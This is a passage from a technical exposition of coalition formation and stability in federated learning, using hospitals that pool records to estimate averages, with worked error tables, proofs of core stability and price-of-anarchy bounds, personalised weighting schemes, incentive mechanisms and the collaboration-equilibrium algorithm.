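| {1}, {2}, {3} | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 |
| {1}, {2,3} | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 1.72, 0.389 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 |
| {1,2,3} | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.408 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

For example, when hospital 2, which has 5 records, joins hospital 3, which has 25, hospital 2's noise falls from 2 to 10/30 = 0.33, but its bias rises from 0 to (25² + 25²)/30² = 1.39.

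If every hospital has 5 records, the grand coalition is best for all of them, and it is the only partition that is core-stable or individually stable. If every hospital has 25 records, the only such partition puts each hospital on its own.

When hospitals 1, 2 and 3 have 5, 5 and 25 records, hospital 3 would most like to join with just one of the small hospitals. Hospitals 1 and 2 prefer each other, because a large partner would pull the estimate towards its own patients. The only stable partition is {1,2}, {3}, under both core stability and individual stability. Hospital 3 does not want to join the pair, since its error would rise from 0.4 to 0.408.

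### The threshold for hospitals of equal size

Suppose M hospitals with n records each form a group. Then N = Mn and S = Mn², and the formula simplifies to

error = σ² + (μ/n − σ²)/M.

Each new member lowers the error if μ/n is greater than σ² and raises it if μ/n is smaller. The two are equal when n = μ/σ², which the rest of this section calls the threshold t. Here t = 10. If each hospital has fewer than t records, the grand coalition is the only core-stable partition. If each has more, the only core-stable partition leaves every hospital on its own. At exactly t records, each hospital has an error of σ² in any group, so every partition is core-stable.

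A very large group estimates the average of all hospitals almost perfectly, so each member's error is about σ², the typical squared distance between one hospital and that average. A hospital working alone with n records has an error of μ/n. The two errors are equal at the threshold, n = μ/σ², where a hospital's own noisy estimate is as accurate as perfect knowledge of the average hospital.

### Two hospitals never disagree

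Let hospitals a and b have different numbers of records. Hospital a gains from a merger if

μ/n_a > μ/(n_a + n_b) + 2σ²n_b²/(n_a + n_b)².

Subtracting the noise term on the right leaves μn_b/(n_a(n_a + n_b)) on the left. Multiplying both sides by n_a(n_a + n_b)²/(σ²n_b) and dividing by n_a + n_b gives

t > 2n_an_b/(n_a + n_b).

The right-hand side is the harmonic mean of the two numbers of records. It is symmetric in a and b, so hospital b gains under the same condition. With 5 and 25 records, the harmonic mean is 8.33 and both hospitals gain. With 8 and 15, it is 10.43 and both lose. The harmonic mean is always less than twice the smaller number, so a hospital with at most t/2 records and a partner of any size both gain by pairing.

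The two hospitals agree about whether to merge, but the smaller one gains more. Hospital a's gain is (n_b/n_a)² times hospital b's, so when they have 5 and 25 records, the smaller hospital gains 25 times as much (0.278 compared with 0.011).

The pursuit game, in which a clinic wants to join a hospital that wants to be alone, therefore cannot arise between two hospitals here. Disagreements can arise when there are three. For example, if a hospital with 5 records joined a group of two hospitals with 5 and 25 records, both small hospitals would gain, but the large one's error would rise from 0.389 to 0.408.

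### Small and large hospitals

For groups of any size, a single hospital j gains by joining a group Q if

n_j(N_Q + S_Q/N_Q) < t(N_Q + n_j),

where N_Q is the group's number of records and S_Q the sum of its members' squared numbers. With one partner, this is the harmonic-mean condition again.

Donahue and Kleinberg use such comparisons to study hospitals of two sizes, small and large. There are three cases.

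**Every hospital is above the threshold.** If n_j and the sizes of all members of Q exceed t, then n_jN_Q > tN_Q and n_jS_Q/N_Q > tn_j. The condition for joining fails, so every hospital does best alone, and the only core-stable partition is the one with each hospital alone.

**When nobody is above the threshold**, the grand coalition is core-stable, although some members may prefer a smaller one. Suppose one hospital has 9 records and thirty clinics have 1 each. The hospital's error is 0.868 in the grand coalition and would be 0.830 with only twelve of the clinics. But those twelve clinics' errors would rise from 1.28 to 1.59, so they would refuse to join.

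Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, extend this result from two sizes to any mixture of sizes up to t. Suppose a group A blocks the grand coalition, and let B be everyone else. Multiply each member's gain by its number of records and add up the results. After some rearrangement, the total is positive only if

N_AS_B + (N_B²/N_A)S_A > tN_B(N_A + N_B).

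If no hospital has more than t records, S_A is at most tN_A and S_B is at most tN_B. The left-hand side is then at most tN_AN_B + tN_B², which equals the right-hand side, so the inequality fails and A cannot block.

**Small hospitals are below the threshold and large ones above it.** Small hospitals then always welcome more small ones, and large hospitals always dislike having more large ones in their group. An individually stable partition exists, and a short procedure finds it:

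1. Put all the small hospitals in one group.
2. Add large hospitals one at a time, for as long as the large members are no worse off than they would be alone.
3. If the small hospitals are now worse off than they were without any large ones, remove all the large ones again.

If the large hospitals stay, no other large hospital wants to join, because it would do better alone. If step 3 removes them, the small hospitals refuse any that try to return. As large hospitals join, a small hospital's error either falls from the start or rises and then falls, so if the number reached in step 2 is bad for the small hospitals, any smaller number is bad for them too. In the example with 5, 5 and 25 records, no large hospital enters, and the procedure gives {1,2}, {3}.

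### Why that partition may not be core-stable

The procedure protects against moves by single hospitals but not by groups. Donahue and Kleinberg give a counterexample for groups with μ = 100, σ² = 1, seventy small hospitals and at least seven large ones. The errors they report correspond to 11 records for a small hospital and 106 for a large one.

| Group | Error of small members | Error of large members |
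|---|---|---|
| 70 small | 1.1156 | |
| 1 large | | 0.94340 |
| 70 small, 3 large | 1.1073 | 0.93269 |
| 70 small, 4 large | 1.1028 | 0.94366 |
| 68 small, 4 large | 1.1053 | 0.94315 |

The procedure stops at a group of 70 small and three large hospitals, because a fourth large one would do very slightly worse by joining than by staying alone. But 68 of the small hospitals could leave and form a group with four large hospitals that are still alone, and all 72 would gain. Leaving out two small hospitals gives the large ones just enough extra weight in the average to make joining worthwhile. The small hospitals would gain only about 0.2% and the large ones about 0.03%, so even a modest penalty for moving would stop them.

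The core is not empty when the example has exactly seven large hospitals, because this partition is core-stable: 68 small with four large, two small with two large, and one large alone. Any group that lowers the error of one of the 68 needs at least four large members, and their error would then be no lower than the 0.94315 that four of the seven already have. The other two small hospitals, whose error is 1.75, could improve only with a third large partner, but that would raise the large members' error to at least 0.96, which is higher than their error alone.

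### Whether the core can ever be empty

Donahue and Kleinberg asked in their first paper whether the core is non-empty for arbitrary numbers of records. They answered this for cases where all the hospitals are on the same side of the threshold. No later paper appears to have answered it for cases where some are above and others below.

For three hospitals the answer is yes, and the error formula is enough to prove it. Comparing the errors of hospital a with two possible partners b and c shows that it prefers the smaller one exactly when the harmonic mean of a and b plus the harmonic mean of a and c is greater than t. Order the hospitals by size, so that 1 is the smallest and 3 the largest. Each hospital has two harmonic means with the others, and their sum is smallest for hospital 1 and largest for hospital 3. So if a hospital prefers its smaller partner, every larger hospital does too. That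 leaves three possibilities:

- All three prefer the smaller partner, and hospitals 1 and 2 choose each other.
- All three prefer the larger partner, and hospitals 2 and 3 choose each other.
- Hospital 1 prefers the larger partner and hospital 3 the smaller, so they choose each other.

The preferences can therefore never run in a circle, as they do in the three-player cycle. Two of the hospitals, i and j, choose each other. We can pair them if both gain from it, and otherwise leave all three hospitals alone. No pair can block this partition, because each pair includes i or j, and neither could gain. Only the grand coalition could block it. If it does, then i and j prefer it to any pair and to being alone, and the third hospital prefers it to being alone, so the grand coalition is itself core-stable.

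With four or more hospitals there are intermediate groups to consider, and this argument no longer covers every case.

### The partition with the lowest total error

A health ministry might care less about which groups are stable than about the average error over all patients. Donahue and Kleinberg's second paper therefore defines the total cost of a partition as the sum of the hospitals' errors, each multiplied by its number of records. For a group C this comes to

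cost of C = μ + σ²(N_C − S_C/N_C).

Each group therefore adds μ to the total, plus an amount that reflects how mixed the group is. A hospital on its own adds exactly μ. Merging groups removes one μ for each group that disappears but makes the remaining groups more mixed.

Leaving every hospital on its own can be very bad, and so can putting them all together. Suppose there are many hospitals. If each has a hundredth of the threshold number of records, leaving them alone gives nearly 100 times as much error as putting them together. If each has 100 times the threshold, the ratio is reversed.

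There are exponentially many partitions, but a simple algorithm finds the one with the lowest overall error in a single pass through the hospitals. It starts with every hospital alone, then adds them to one group from smallest to largest, stopping at the first hospital whose own error would rise if it joined.

The proof uses two facts. A lone hospital gains by joining a group exactly when its joining lowers the total cost, because both conditions reduce to the joining inequality above. Swapping a group member for a smaller hospital that is alone lowers the total cost. Donahue and Kleinberg start from an arbitrary partition and turn it into the one the procedure produces without ever raising the cost. They remove the hospitals that would rather be alone, merge the remaining groups, release the largest members where necessary, and swap large members for smaller hospitals that are alone.

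### Why the cheapest partition may be unstable

The cheapest partition need not be stable, as an example with 1, 8 and 15 records shows.

| Partition | Error with 1 record | Error with 8 | Error with 15 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {8}, {15} | 10 | 1.25 | 0.667 | 30 |
| {1}, {8,15} | 10 | 1.285 | 0.677 | 30.435 |
| {1,15}, {8} | 2.383 | 1.25 | 0.633 | 21.875 |
| {1,8}, {15} | 2.691 | 1.136 | 0.667 | 21.778 |
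| {1,8,15} | 1.837 | 1.253 | 0.670 | 21.917 |

The procedure groups the hospitals with 1 and 8 records and stops there, because joining them would raise the error of the hospital with 15 records from 0.667 to 0.670. But the smallest hospital would rather join the largest, which welcomes it. That move lowers the combined cost of those two hospitals by 0.816 and raises the cost of the hospital with 8 records by 0.914. The only individually stable partition is {1,15}, {8}, whose total cost is 21.875/21.778 = 1.0045 times the minimum.

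The ranking also depends on how the hospitals' errors are weighted. If each hospital's error has the same weight, the grand coalition has the lowest total, 3.76, compared with 4.27 for {1,15}, {8} and 4.49 for {1,8}, {15}. Donahue and Kleinberg suggest equal weights when each data holder is one person, as with phones, and weighting by number of records when each record is a patient.

### A bound on the cost of stability

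The price of anarchy compares the most expensive stable partition with the cheapest partition of any kind. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that for individually stable partitions the ratio is at most 9, whatever the numbers of records. They compare the highest error a hospital can have in a stable partition with the lowest it can have anywhere:

| Hospital's number of records | Highest error if stable | Lowest error anywhere | Ratio |
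|---|---|---|---|
| at least (t + 1)/2 | μ/n | μ/(2n) | 2 |
| between t/9 and (t + 1)/2 | μ/n | σ² | at most 9 |
| less than t/9, with partners who have at least t/3 in total | 7.25σ² | σ² | 7.25 |
| less than t/9, with partners who have less than t/3 in total | treated separately | σ² | |

Each entry μ/n is a hospital's error when it works alone, which is the most it will accept because it can always leave. A hospital's error is lowest when its partners have one record each, because their differences then cancel most thoroughly. As the number of such partners grows, the error of a hospital with fewer than (t + 1)/2 records approaches σ² but never goes below it. A larger hospital has a best number of such partners, and its error with that number is at least half of μ/n.

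A very small hospital could have an enormous error alone, so the third line uses its partners' records instead. If the partners have at least t/3 records, the noise is at most 3σ². The bias is at most 2σ², even if a single partner holds all the other records. The total is therefore at most 5σ², so the proof's bound of 7.25σ² is looser than necessary.

The last line covers small groups whose members all have fewer than t/3 records. Hospitals of that size always welcome one another. If there were two such groups, the largest member of one would gain by moving to the other. A stable partition therefore contains at most one such group, and the group's total cost is less than 1.5μ.

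If some hospital has at least t/3 records, its own cost is at most μ in the stable partition and at least μ/3 in the lowest-cost partition. Adding this 1.5μ to its cost in the stable partition gives a ratio of at most 2.5μ/(μ/3) = 7.5, which is still below 9. If no hospital has that many records, the only stable partition is the grand coalition, which is also the lowest-cost partition.

Using 5σ² in the third line allows the cut-off to move from t/9 to t/7.5. The largest ratio in the table is then 7.5, the small group's cost is less than 1.47μ, and absorbing it gives at most 7.4, so the same argument proves a bound of 7.5. Other researchers still cite the bound of 9, including Hasan (2026) in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*.

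The true worst case is probably much lower, but it is well above 1.0045. Suppose 100 hospitals have 1,000 records each and 500 clinics have one each. If every hospital takes five clinics, the partition is individually stable. A clinic would benefit from moving to another hospital, but that hospital would refuse because a sixth clinic would raise its error. This partition has a cost of 1,997. The lowest-cost partition puts all the clinics together and leaves each hospital alone, for a cost of 1,509, so the ratio is 1.32. Taking five clinics reduces each hospital's error by only 0.2%, while the clinics have an error of about 2.0 instead of 1.02. The first partition is not core-stable, because the 500 clinics would all lower their error by leaving together.

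### When hospitals know more than their number of records

In the model, a hospital knows how many records everyone has and whether these numbers are above or below t, but not whether its own patients are unusual. The errors are averages over all the hospitals it might be and all the partners it might meet. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, explain that the population of hospitals can be the existing spread of true averages, like the spread of infection rates among towns, rather than the result of a lottery.

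The model averages over the hospitals' possible true averages, so it can recommend a merger that harms both. Suppose the hospitals with 5 and 25 records have true averages that differ by d days. Merging helps both if d² is less than μ(n_a + n_b)/(n_an_b) = 2.4, and harms both otherwise. The expected value of d² is 2σ² = 2, so the model recommends merging. But if the true averages follow a bell curve, d² exceeds 2.4 in about 27% of such pairs. A coordinator that compares the two hospitals' separate estimates would have some evidence of when this happens. Methods that cluster data holders by the similarity of their data use this kind of information, which the game leaves out.

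The pursuit game can return if hospitals know how noisy their data are. Suppose two hospitals have 8 records each, and the variance among patients is 2 in the first and 18 in the second, so the average is still 10. The model uses only this average, so both hospitals expect a merger to reduce their error from 1.25 to 1.125. But the first hospital's error alone is actually 0.25 and the second's is 2.25, while each can expect 1.125 together. If the hospitals know this, the second wants to merge and the first does not.

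The model also assumes that a hospital judges its estimates by squared error, which counts overestimates and underestimates as equally bad and large errors as disproportionately bad. A hospital may also care about the worst case, or about how its error compares with its partners'. Donahue and Kleinberg prove a limit on how unequal the errors can be. In a group that no member would rather leave to be alone, the ratio of two members' errors never exceeds the inverse ratio of their numbers of records, so a member with half as many records as another has at most twice its error.

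### Beyond estimating an average

The same formulas hold approximately for linear regression, where a hospital predicts recovery time from several characteristics of a patient. With D coefficients, the noise is about D times as large. If the characteristics have similar scales and the coefficients vary equally between hospitals, the bias is also D times as large, so the threshold does not change.

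The approximation is accurate only when a hospital has many more records than coefficients. If the characteristics are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the exact error of a hospital alone is μD/(n − D − 1). For 10 records and 5 coefficients, this is 1.25μ, while the approximation gives 0.5μ. The approximation is therefore least accurate for the smallest hospitals, which have the most to gain from partners.

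Neural networks have no such formula. Researchers often find that a model's error falls as a power of the amount of data, and Donahue and Kleinberg take this to suggest that similar cost functions may apply more widely. This is a weaker basis than the exact calculation for averages, because the proofs compare errors that sometimes differ only in the fourth decimal place. Hasan does not assume that merging groups lowers the loss, since this is generally false when data differ between holders and the training problem has many local optima. He allows each group to have an arbitrary value, which must be estimated by training, but this loses the threshold and the results that follow from it.

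## Hospitals that adapt the shared model to their own patients

When every hospital has more records than the threshold μ/σ², a single shared model makes all of them worse off than working alone. Donahue and Kleinberg also study two methods in which hospitals learn from each other but each gets its own estimate. In coarse-grained federation, a hospital mixes the group's average with its own estimate. In fine-grained federation, it chooses a separate weight for every partner. The examples again use μ = 10 and σ² = 1.

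### Mixing the group's average with one's own estimate

Under coarse-grained federation, hospital j picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and uses

w · (its own estimate) + (1 − w) · (the group's average).

With w = 0 a hospital uses the shared model unchanged, and with w = 1 it works alone. The group's average still weights each hospital by its number of records.

It helps to separate hospital j's own records from those of its partners. Its own estimate has an error of μ/n_j. Let R be the partners' total number of records and K the sum of their squared numbers. If hospital j used only its partners' average, its error would be

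p = μ/R + σ²(1 + K/R²).

The random error in hospital j's own records is unrelated to whatever makes its partners' average wrong. The best mixture therefore weights the two estimates in inverse proportion to their errors, which gives

1/error = n_j/μ + 1/p.

Donahue and Kleinberg write the same result as

error = (μR + σ²B) / (RN + n_jBσ²/μ), where B = K + R² and N = R + n_j.

The best weight is w = σ²B/(σ²B + μNR/n_j), which always lies strictly between 0 and 1.

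Since 1/p is positive, the error is always below μ/n_j, no matter how many records the hospital has or how different its partners are. A very different partner gets little weight but still helps slightly on average. The grand coalition is therefore individually stable, because a single member's only alternative is to train alone.

If every hospital has n records, p falls with each new member, so the grand coalition is the only core-stable partition for any n. For example, three hospitals with 30 records each have an error of 0.333 when they train alone. Using one shared model would raise each hospital's error to 0.778, but using the best mixture lowers it to 0.278.

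### A large partner that three small hospitals would rather do without

Now there is also a fourth hospital, with 300 records. Each small hospital's error alone is 1/3, so n_j/μ = 3. If the three small hospitals form a group, each has two partners with 60 records in total, so p = 10/60 + 1 + 1,800/3,600 = 1.667 and each one's error is 1/(3 + 0.6) = 0.278. In the grand coalition, p for a small hospital is 10/360 + 1 + 91,800/129,600 = 1.736, and its error is 1/(3 + 0.576) = 0.280.

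The large hospital reduces the noise in the partners' average, but it supplies 300 of the 360 records, so the average mostly reflects its patients. The three small hospitals would gain by leaving together, so the grand coalition is not core-stable. If they left, the large hospital's error would rise from 0.0326 to 0.0333.

For hospitals of two sizes, Donahue and Kleinberg prove that a strictly core-stable partition always exists:

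- If the small hospitals prefer a group of their own to the grand coalition, the partition with all the small hospitals in one group and all the large ones in another is strictly core-stable.
- If they prefer the grand coalition, the grand coalition is strictly core-stable.

The theorem's wording assigns ties to the first case, but its proof shows that in a tie the grand coalition is the strictly core-stable one. If the small hospitals are indifferent, the large ones can join them and gain without harming anyone.

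The proof depends on how errors change as hospitals join a group. Both kinds of hospital always benefit from more small partners. As with one shared model, adding large hospitals makes a small hospital's error either fall from the start or rise and then fall. Its best group therefore contains all the small hospitals and either none or all of the large ones. If it contains none, the large hospitals do best together. If it contains all, no small hospital will join a breakaway group, and the large hospitals would have larger errors if they left without the small ones.

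In the example, the three small hospitals therefore form one group and the large one stays alone. If there were a second large hospital, the small hospitals' error in the grand coalition would be 0.270, because the peculiarities of the two large hospitals partly cancel. All five would then stay together.

### A separate weight for every partner

The small hospitals reject the large one because they can reduce its influence only by reducing that of everyone else too. Fine-grained federation removes this restriction. Hospital j chooses a weight v_ji for each hospital i, including itself, so that the weights add up to one. Let V_i = σ² + μ/n_i, which is the expected squared distance between hospital i's estimate and the average of all hospitals. Let Q be the sum of 1/V_i over hospital j's partners. The best weights are

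v_jj = (1 + σ²Q) / (1 + V_jQ) for itself, and

v_jk = (μ/n_j) / (V_k(1 + V_jQ)) for each partner k.

A partner's weight is thus proportional to 1/V_k. This gives the large hospital only 1.29 times the weight of a small one, although it has ten times as many records. Beyond a certain point, more records only give a more precise estimate of that hospital's own average, which may be far from the other hospitals' averages.

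A small hospital in the grand coalition of four would use these weights:

| Method | Itself | Each other small hospital | Large hospital | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 7.7% | 7.7% | 76.9% | 1.481 |
| Coarse-grained | 83.9% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 0.280 |
| Fine-grained | 80.8% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 0.269 |

The small hospitals now prefer the grand coalition, since forming a group of three would still give them an error of 0.278. The large hospital's error is still 0.0326 because its three partners are alike, so it has no reason to weight them differently.

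A hospital can match the error it would get in any smaller group by joining the grand coalition and giving the hospitals outside that group a weight of zero. Each hospital's weights affect only its own estimate, so all hospitals can do this at once. Because the best weights are all positive, a hospital's error is strictly higher in any group that leaves someone out. Every hospital therefore prefers the grand coalition to any other group, so the grand coalition is the only core-stable partition.

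Donahue and Kleinberg prove a limit on how unequal the errors can be, and it also holds under fine-grained federation. In the example, the large hospital has ten times as many records as a small one, and the small hospital's error is 8.3 times the large one's.

The conflicts in the previous section thus came from having to share one model. A hospital that must use the group's average cares a lot about who is in the group. If it can mix the average with its own estimate, it always wants some partners but may object to a particular one. If it can weight each partner separately, it has no reason to object to anybody.

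Experiments with neural networks suggest that relying on a single shared model can greatly reduce participation. In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated data holders that send updates only if the shared model beats their own on held-out data. In two image-recognition tasks, fewer than 12% of holders kept participating under three standard methods. The first averaged model was worse than many holders' own models, so those holders rejected it, and the next model, built from fewer updates, was worse still. When the server chose the averaging weights to keep holders in, 51–54% participated. The holders also tested mixtures of their own model with the average of the others, and an intermediate mixture was the most accurate, as the coarse-grained formula predicts, although that formula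 was derived for simple averages.

### Finding the right weights

The zero-weight argument assumes that a hospital knows the best weights. In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, these depend on μ/σ² and on every hospital's number of records. Suppose a small hospital in the example thinks σ² is 0.1 when it is 1, and so underestimates how much hospitals differ. It will give 40% of the weight to the large hospital and only 35% to itself, and its error will be 0.665, twice what it would be alone. Overestimating σ² does much less harm. If the hospital thinks σ² is 10, it will rely almost entirely on its own records, and its error will be 0.318, slightly lower than it would be alone.

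Weights based on numbers of records also ignore which partners are similar. *SP-CACW* (Kiselman and Levy, 2026) studies a data holder that trains a model only for itself. In each round it sends its current model to the others, which return gradients showing how to change the model to fit their own data better. The holder combines these gradients using weights that minimise a bound on its training error. A partner's weight is smaller if its gradients are noisy, and zero if its bias exceeds a cut-off. In Donahue and Kleinberg's model no weight is ever zero, because a hospital cannot tell which of its partners are unusual.

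In Kiselman and Levy's method, a holder also does not know the biases in advance, so it estimates them during training from a running average of the differences between each partner's gradients and its own. If n₀ holders, including itself, have the same kind of data, the bound shrinks by a factor of √n₀ compared with working alone, whereas equal averaging over everyone leaves a bias that more training does not remove. The calculation of the best weights simplifies by treating the biases as constant, although they depend on the current model. In tests on images and text, the method matched or beat other personalised methods.

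### Communication and privacy

In the simple averaging problem, each hospital sends its estimate once and a server can calculate everybody's weighted average. Training separate neural networks with Kiselman and Levy's method takes much more work. If thirty hospitals each train their own model and ask all the others for gradients, they need 30 × 29 = 870 gradients per round, compared with 30 updates for a shared model. *Adaptive collaboration* methods also need holders to be willing to do this work for one another, and *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) assumes that every holder agrees to calculate gradients for any other holder's model. The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) notes that learning how similar the holders are adds significant communication, although contacting only a sample of them reduces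 it.

Even a small cost per partner can bring back the problem of group formation. Suppose thirty hospitals have 30 records each, and each partner costs a hospital the equivalent of 0.001 in error. The eighth partner lowers a hospital's error by 0.00116 and the ninth by 0.00093, so each hospital wants eight partners, making a group of nine. Three groups of nine and one group of three form a core-stable partition. The three hospitals left over would like to join a larger group, but its members would refuse them. A hospital facing such costs may prefer to name only the few partners it needs.

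Personalised weights also make privacy harder to protect. Donahue and Kleinberg point out that even shared parameters can reveal something about a participant's data. A server that computes one average can hide the individual models, but a hospital that can choose any weights could put all the weight on one partner and obtain that partner's model. A server could prevent this by setting the weights itself, but the hospitals would then have to trust it to set them well.

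### Incentives to contribute

In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, every hospital has a fixed number of records, and sharing what it learned from them is free. If records are costly to collect or label, a hospital may try to benefit from its partners' records without contributing its own.

Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, study this problem for one shared model. In one example, two holders each need records of two kinds of case. One holder sees the first kind 98% of the time, and the other sees the second kind 98% of the time. If each contributes one record, the probability that they have both kinds is about 0.98² ≈ 0.96. If one contributes nothing, the other has to collect about fifty records on average before it sees its rare kind. This can still be an equilibrium, because the holder that collects all the records would miss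 its accuracy target if it collected fewer. They prove that in some games even the best equilibrium requires many times more records than cooperation, and that in others there is no equilibrium unless holders randomise. Personalised models do not remove the incentive to contribute nothing, since a hospital can use its partners' records whether or not it collects any itself.

Payments can help. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, let every holder's data have a different value for every other holder. If holder j contributes s_j records, holder i's accuracy is

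1 − (1 + sum of w_ij s_j over all holders j)^(−β),

where w_ij is the usefulness of j's records to i, and β, between 0 and 1, governs how quickly accuracy improves. They compare two payment rules:

- The externality rule reimburses a holder's costs and charges it for the useful data it receives. It maximises the total benefit minus costs. If no w_ij is negative, it also leaves every holder at least as well off as working alone, provided that each holder's records help at least two others and everyone contributes some but not all of its records.
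- The Shapley rule rewards each holder for what it would add to a group, averaged over all the groups it could join. Holders then contribute too much, and some can end up worse off than alone even if all the data are helpful.

If some w_ij are negative, the externality rule leaves a holder whose data do more harm than good worse off than it would be alone. Alkarmi and colleagues give the example of hospitals whose records follow different clinical protocols. Fine-grained weights would largely avoid this problem, because a hospital could ignore harmful data, which would raise the negative value to zero.

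*Incentivizing Inclusive Contributions in Model Sharing Markets* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) combines payments with personalised models. Holders buy models from others whose data resemble their own, at prices that depend on the buyer's gain and the quality of the seller's model. The paper proves that every holder benefits and that none gains by lying about its training costs. In one experiment, six holders adapted language models to three kinds of financial text, two for each kind. On one kind, accuracy was 84.0% with local training, 78.2% with ordinary averaging and 85.5% with the market method. The market method's gain over local training there is well within the variation between runs, but on another kind it clearly improved accuracy, from 43.2% to 56.3%.

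Honest contribution may come with a loss of efficiency. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (2024) studies holders who estimate averages together and could misreport their data. It finds that, in the worst case, the unavoidable loss grows with the square root of the number of holders.

The guarantees of Alkarmi and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues compare taking part only with working alone, so they do not rule out a blocking coalition. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody joins or leaves during training, so their experiments do not test whether participants would stay in the market if they could go elsewhere.

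## Clients that name the collaborators they need

Cui, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning*, model group formation in which each hospital names only the partners it needs. They assume no formula for a hospital's error, so their model also covers neural networks. Without a formula, however, someone has to train models to find out which partners each hospital needs.

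Let U(i, C) be the quality of the model that holder i gets by training with exactly the members of C. Holder i's utility for a coalition C is the best quality it can reach with any subset of C:

Umax(i, C) = the largest value of U(i, C′) over all subsets C′ of C.

A holder can ignore members who do not help it, as in fine-grained federation. Its necessary collaborators are a set that gives it the highest possible quality, and removing any of them would lower that quality. The benefit graph has an arrow from each necessary collaborator to the holder that needs it.

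### Two conditions for an equilibrium

A partition is a collaboration equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- Inner agreement: in every smaller group that could split off from a coalition, at least one member would be worse off than in the full coalition.
- Outer agreement: in every group that is not in the partition, at least one member would do no better than in its present coalition.

Outer agreement is core stability for the utility Umax. Adding members never lowers Umax, so the grand coalition always satisfies outer agreement, and the condition rules out little by itself. Under Umax, the grand coalition is even Nash-stable and in the strict core.

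The holders divide because inner agreement lets a group split off as soon as it can do so without loss, even if it gains nothing. An equilibrium can therefore exclude a hospital that the others could help without harming their own models. The rule makes sense if helping an outsider takes a little extra computing or meeting time, or slightly reduces privacy, although Umax does not include these burdens.

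### Finding an equilibrium

Six hospitals have 203 possible partitions, but there is no need to check them all. In an example from Cui and colleagues, hospital 1 needs hospital 2, hospital 2 needs hospital 3, and hospital 3 needs hospital 1. Hospital 4 needs hospital 3. Hospitals 5 and 6 need each other, and one of them also needs hospital 4. The algorithm runs like this:

1. Draw the benefit graph and find its strongly connected components. Here they are {1,2,3}, {4} and {5,6}.
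2. Make a coalition of every component whose members need nobody outside it. Only {1,2,3} qualifies.
3. Remove these hospitals and work out whom the others need now. Without hospital 3, hospital 4 needs hospital 5.
4. Repeat with the new graph. Hospitals 4, 5 and 6 now form a single component and become a coalition.

In a variant of the example, hospitals 5 and 6 need only each other. Step 2 then forms both {1,2,3} and {5,6}, and hospital 4 stays alone. Hospital 4 would gain from the others, but none of them would gain from it. The partition {1,2,3,4}, {5,6} violates inner agreement because the first three hospitals could leave hospital 4 without becoming worse off.

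The algorithm never gets stuck, because there is always a component that needs nobody outside it. Suppose instead that every component needed somebody outside. Then one could start at any component, move to another that it needs, and continue this way. Since there are finitely many components, the walk would eventually return to one it had already visited. But then one could follow the arrows from any hospital in the components on this loop to any other, so these hospitals would all belong to a single component rather than several.

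The result satisfies inner agreement because any smaller part of a component has a member who needs someone outside that part. It also satisfies outer agreement because, when a coalition forms, its members get the best model they could get from anyone still available. The top coalition procedure gives a core-stable partition for the same reason.

### Nested data

Suppose hospitals 1, 2 and 3 hold 100, 200 and 300 records from the same regional register, and each larger set contains the smaller ones. Hospital 3 already has all the others' records, so it trains alone. Hospital 2 could learn only from hospital 3, so it also trains alone, and hospital 1 is left without a partner. Cui and colleagues use nested data of this kind to show how collaboration can unravel until every client trains alone.

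If the hospitals estimate an average and the variance among patients is 10, their errors when working alone are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.033. Hospital 3 could share its estimate and reduce the other two hospitals' errors to 0.033 at no loss to itself. The grand coalition satisfies outer agreement, but it violates inner agreement because hospital 3 gets nothing in return. In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, even the largest hospital learns a little from the smallest because all records are different.

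### The same method under another name

The algorithm is essentially the top covering algorithm of Alcalde and Revilla, with the arrows reversed. Top covering finds the set of players reached from each player by following the arrows to preferred partners, and forms the smallest of these sets. That set is always a component that needs nobody outside, since otherwise it would contain a smaller such set. Cui and colleagues' algorithm forms all these components in one round, whereas top covering forms one per round. The order makes no difference, because removing one component does not change what the others need.

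Top responsiveness also requires a player to prefer the smaller of two groups with the same choice set. Umax alone leaves the player indifferent, so this preference must be added as a tie-breaker. It reflects the same reluctance to help outsiders as inner agreement. Dimitrov and Sung's theorem then implies that the result is in the strict core, which is more than the two conditions require. Alcalde and Revilla's result on honesty also applies, so a hospital cannot gain by lying about whom it needs, though it might still gain by falsifying its data so that others seem to need it.

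Top covering needs only each player's best set, so it avoids an objection that Cui and colleagues raise to earlier methods from cooperative game theory. They write that those methods may not work here because nobody knows the payoffs in advance and one holder cannot transfer model quality to another, which is a fair objection to methods that divide money. Aziz and Brandl note that top covering generalises Gale's top trading cycles, a method for swapping goods such as houses. The ring of hospitals 1, 2 and 3 is such a cycle, in which each hospital helps one partner and is helped by the other.

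Both algorithms rely on each hospital having a unique best set. Suppose hospital 1 does equally well with hospital 2 or hospital 3, hospital 2 needs hospital 1, and hospital 3 needs hospital 2. If hospital 1 names hospital 3, the arrows form a ring and the algorithm puts all three hospitals together. But hospitals 1 and 2 could leave together and do no worse, which violates inner agreement. If hospital 1 names hospital 2, the algorithm gives {1,2} and {3}, which is an equilibrium. Outer agreement holds either way, since its proof does not assume uniqueness.

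An equilibrium exists even with such ties, and there is a way to find it if every hospital lists all its best sets:

1. Start with all the remaining hospitals and drop one of them.
2. Drop every hospital that can no longer reach its best result, and continue until nobody else has to go.
3. If anyone remains, continue from step 1 with this smaller group. If nobody remains, restore the group and try dropping a different hospital.
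4. When dropping any single hospital would empty the group, make it a coalition.

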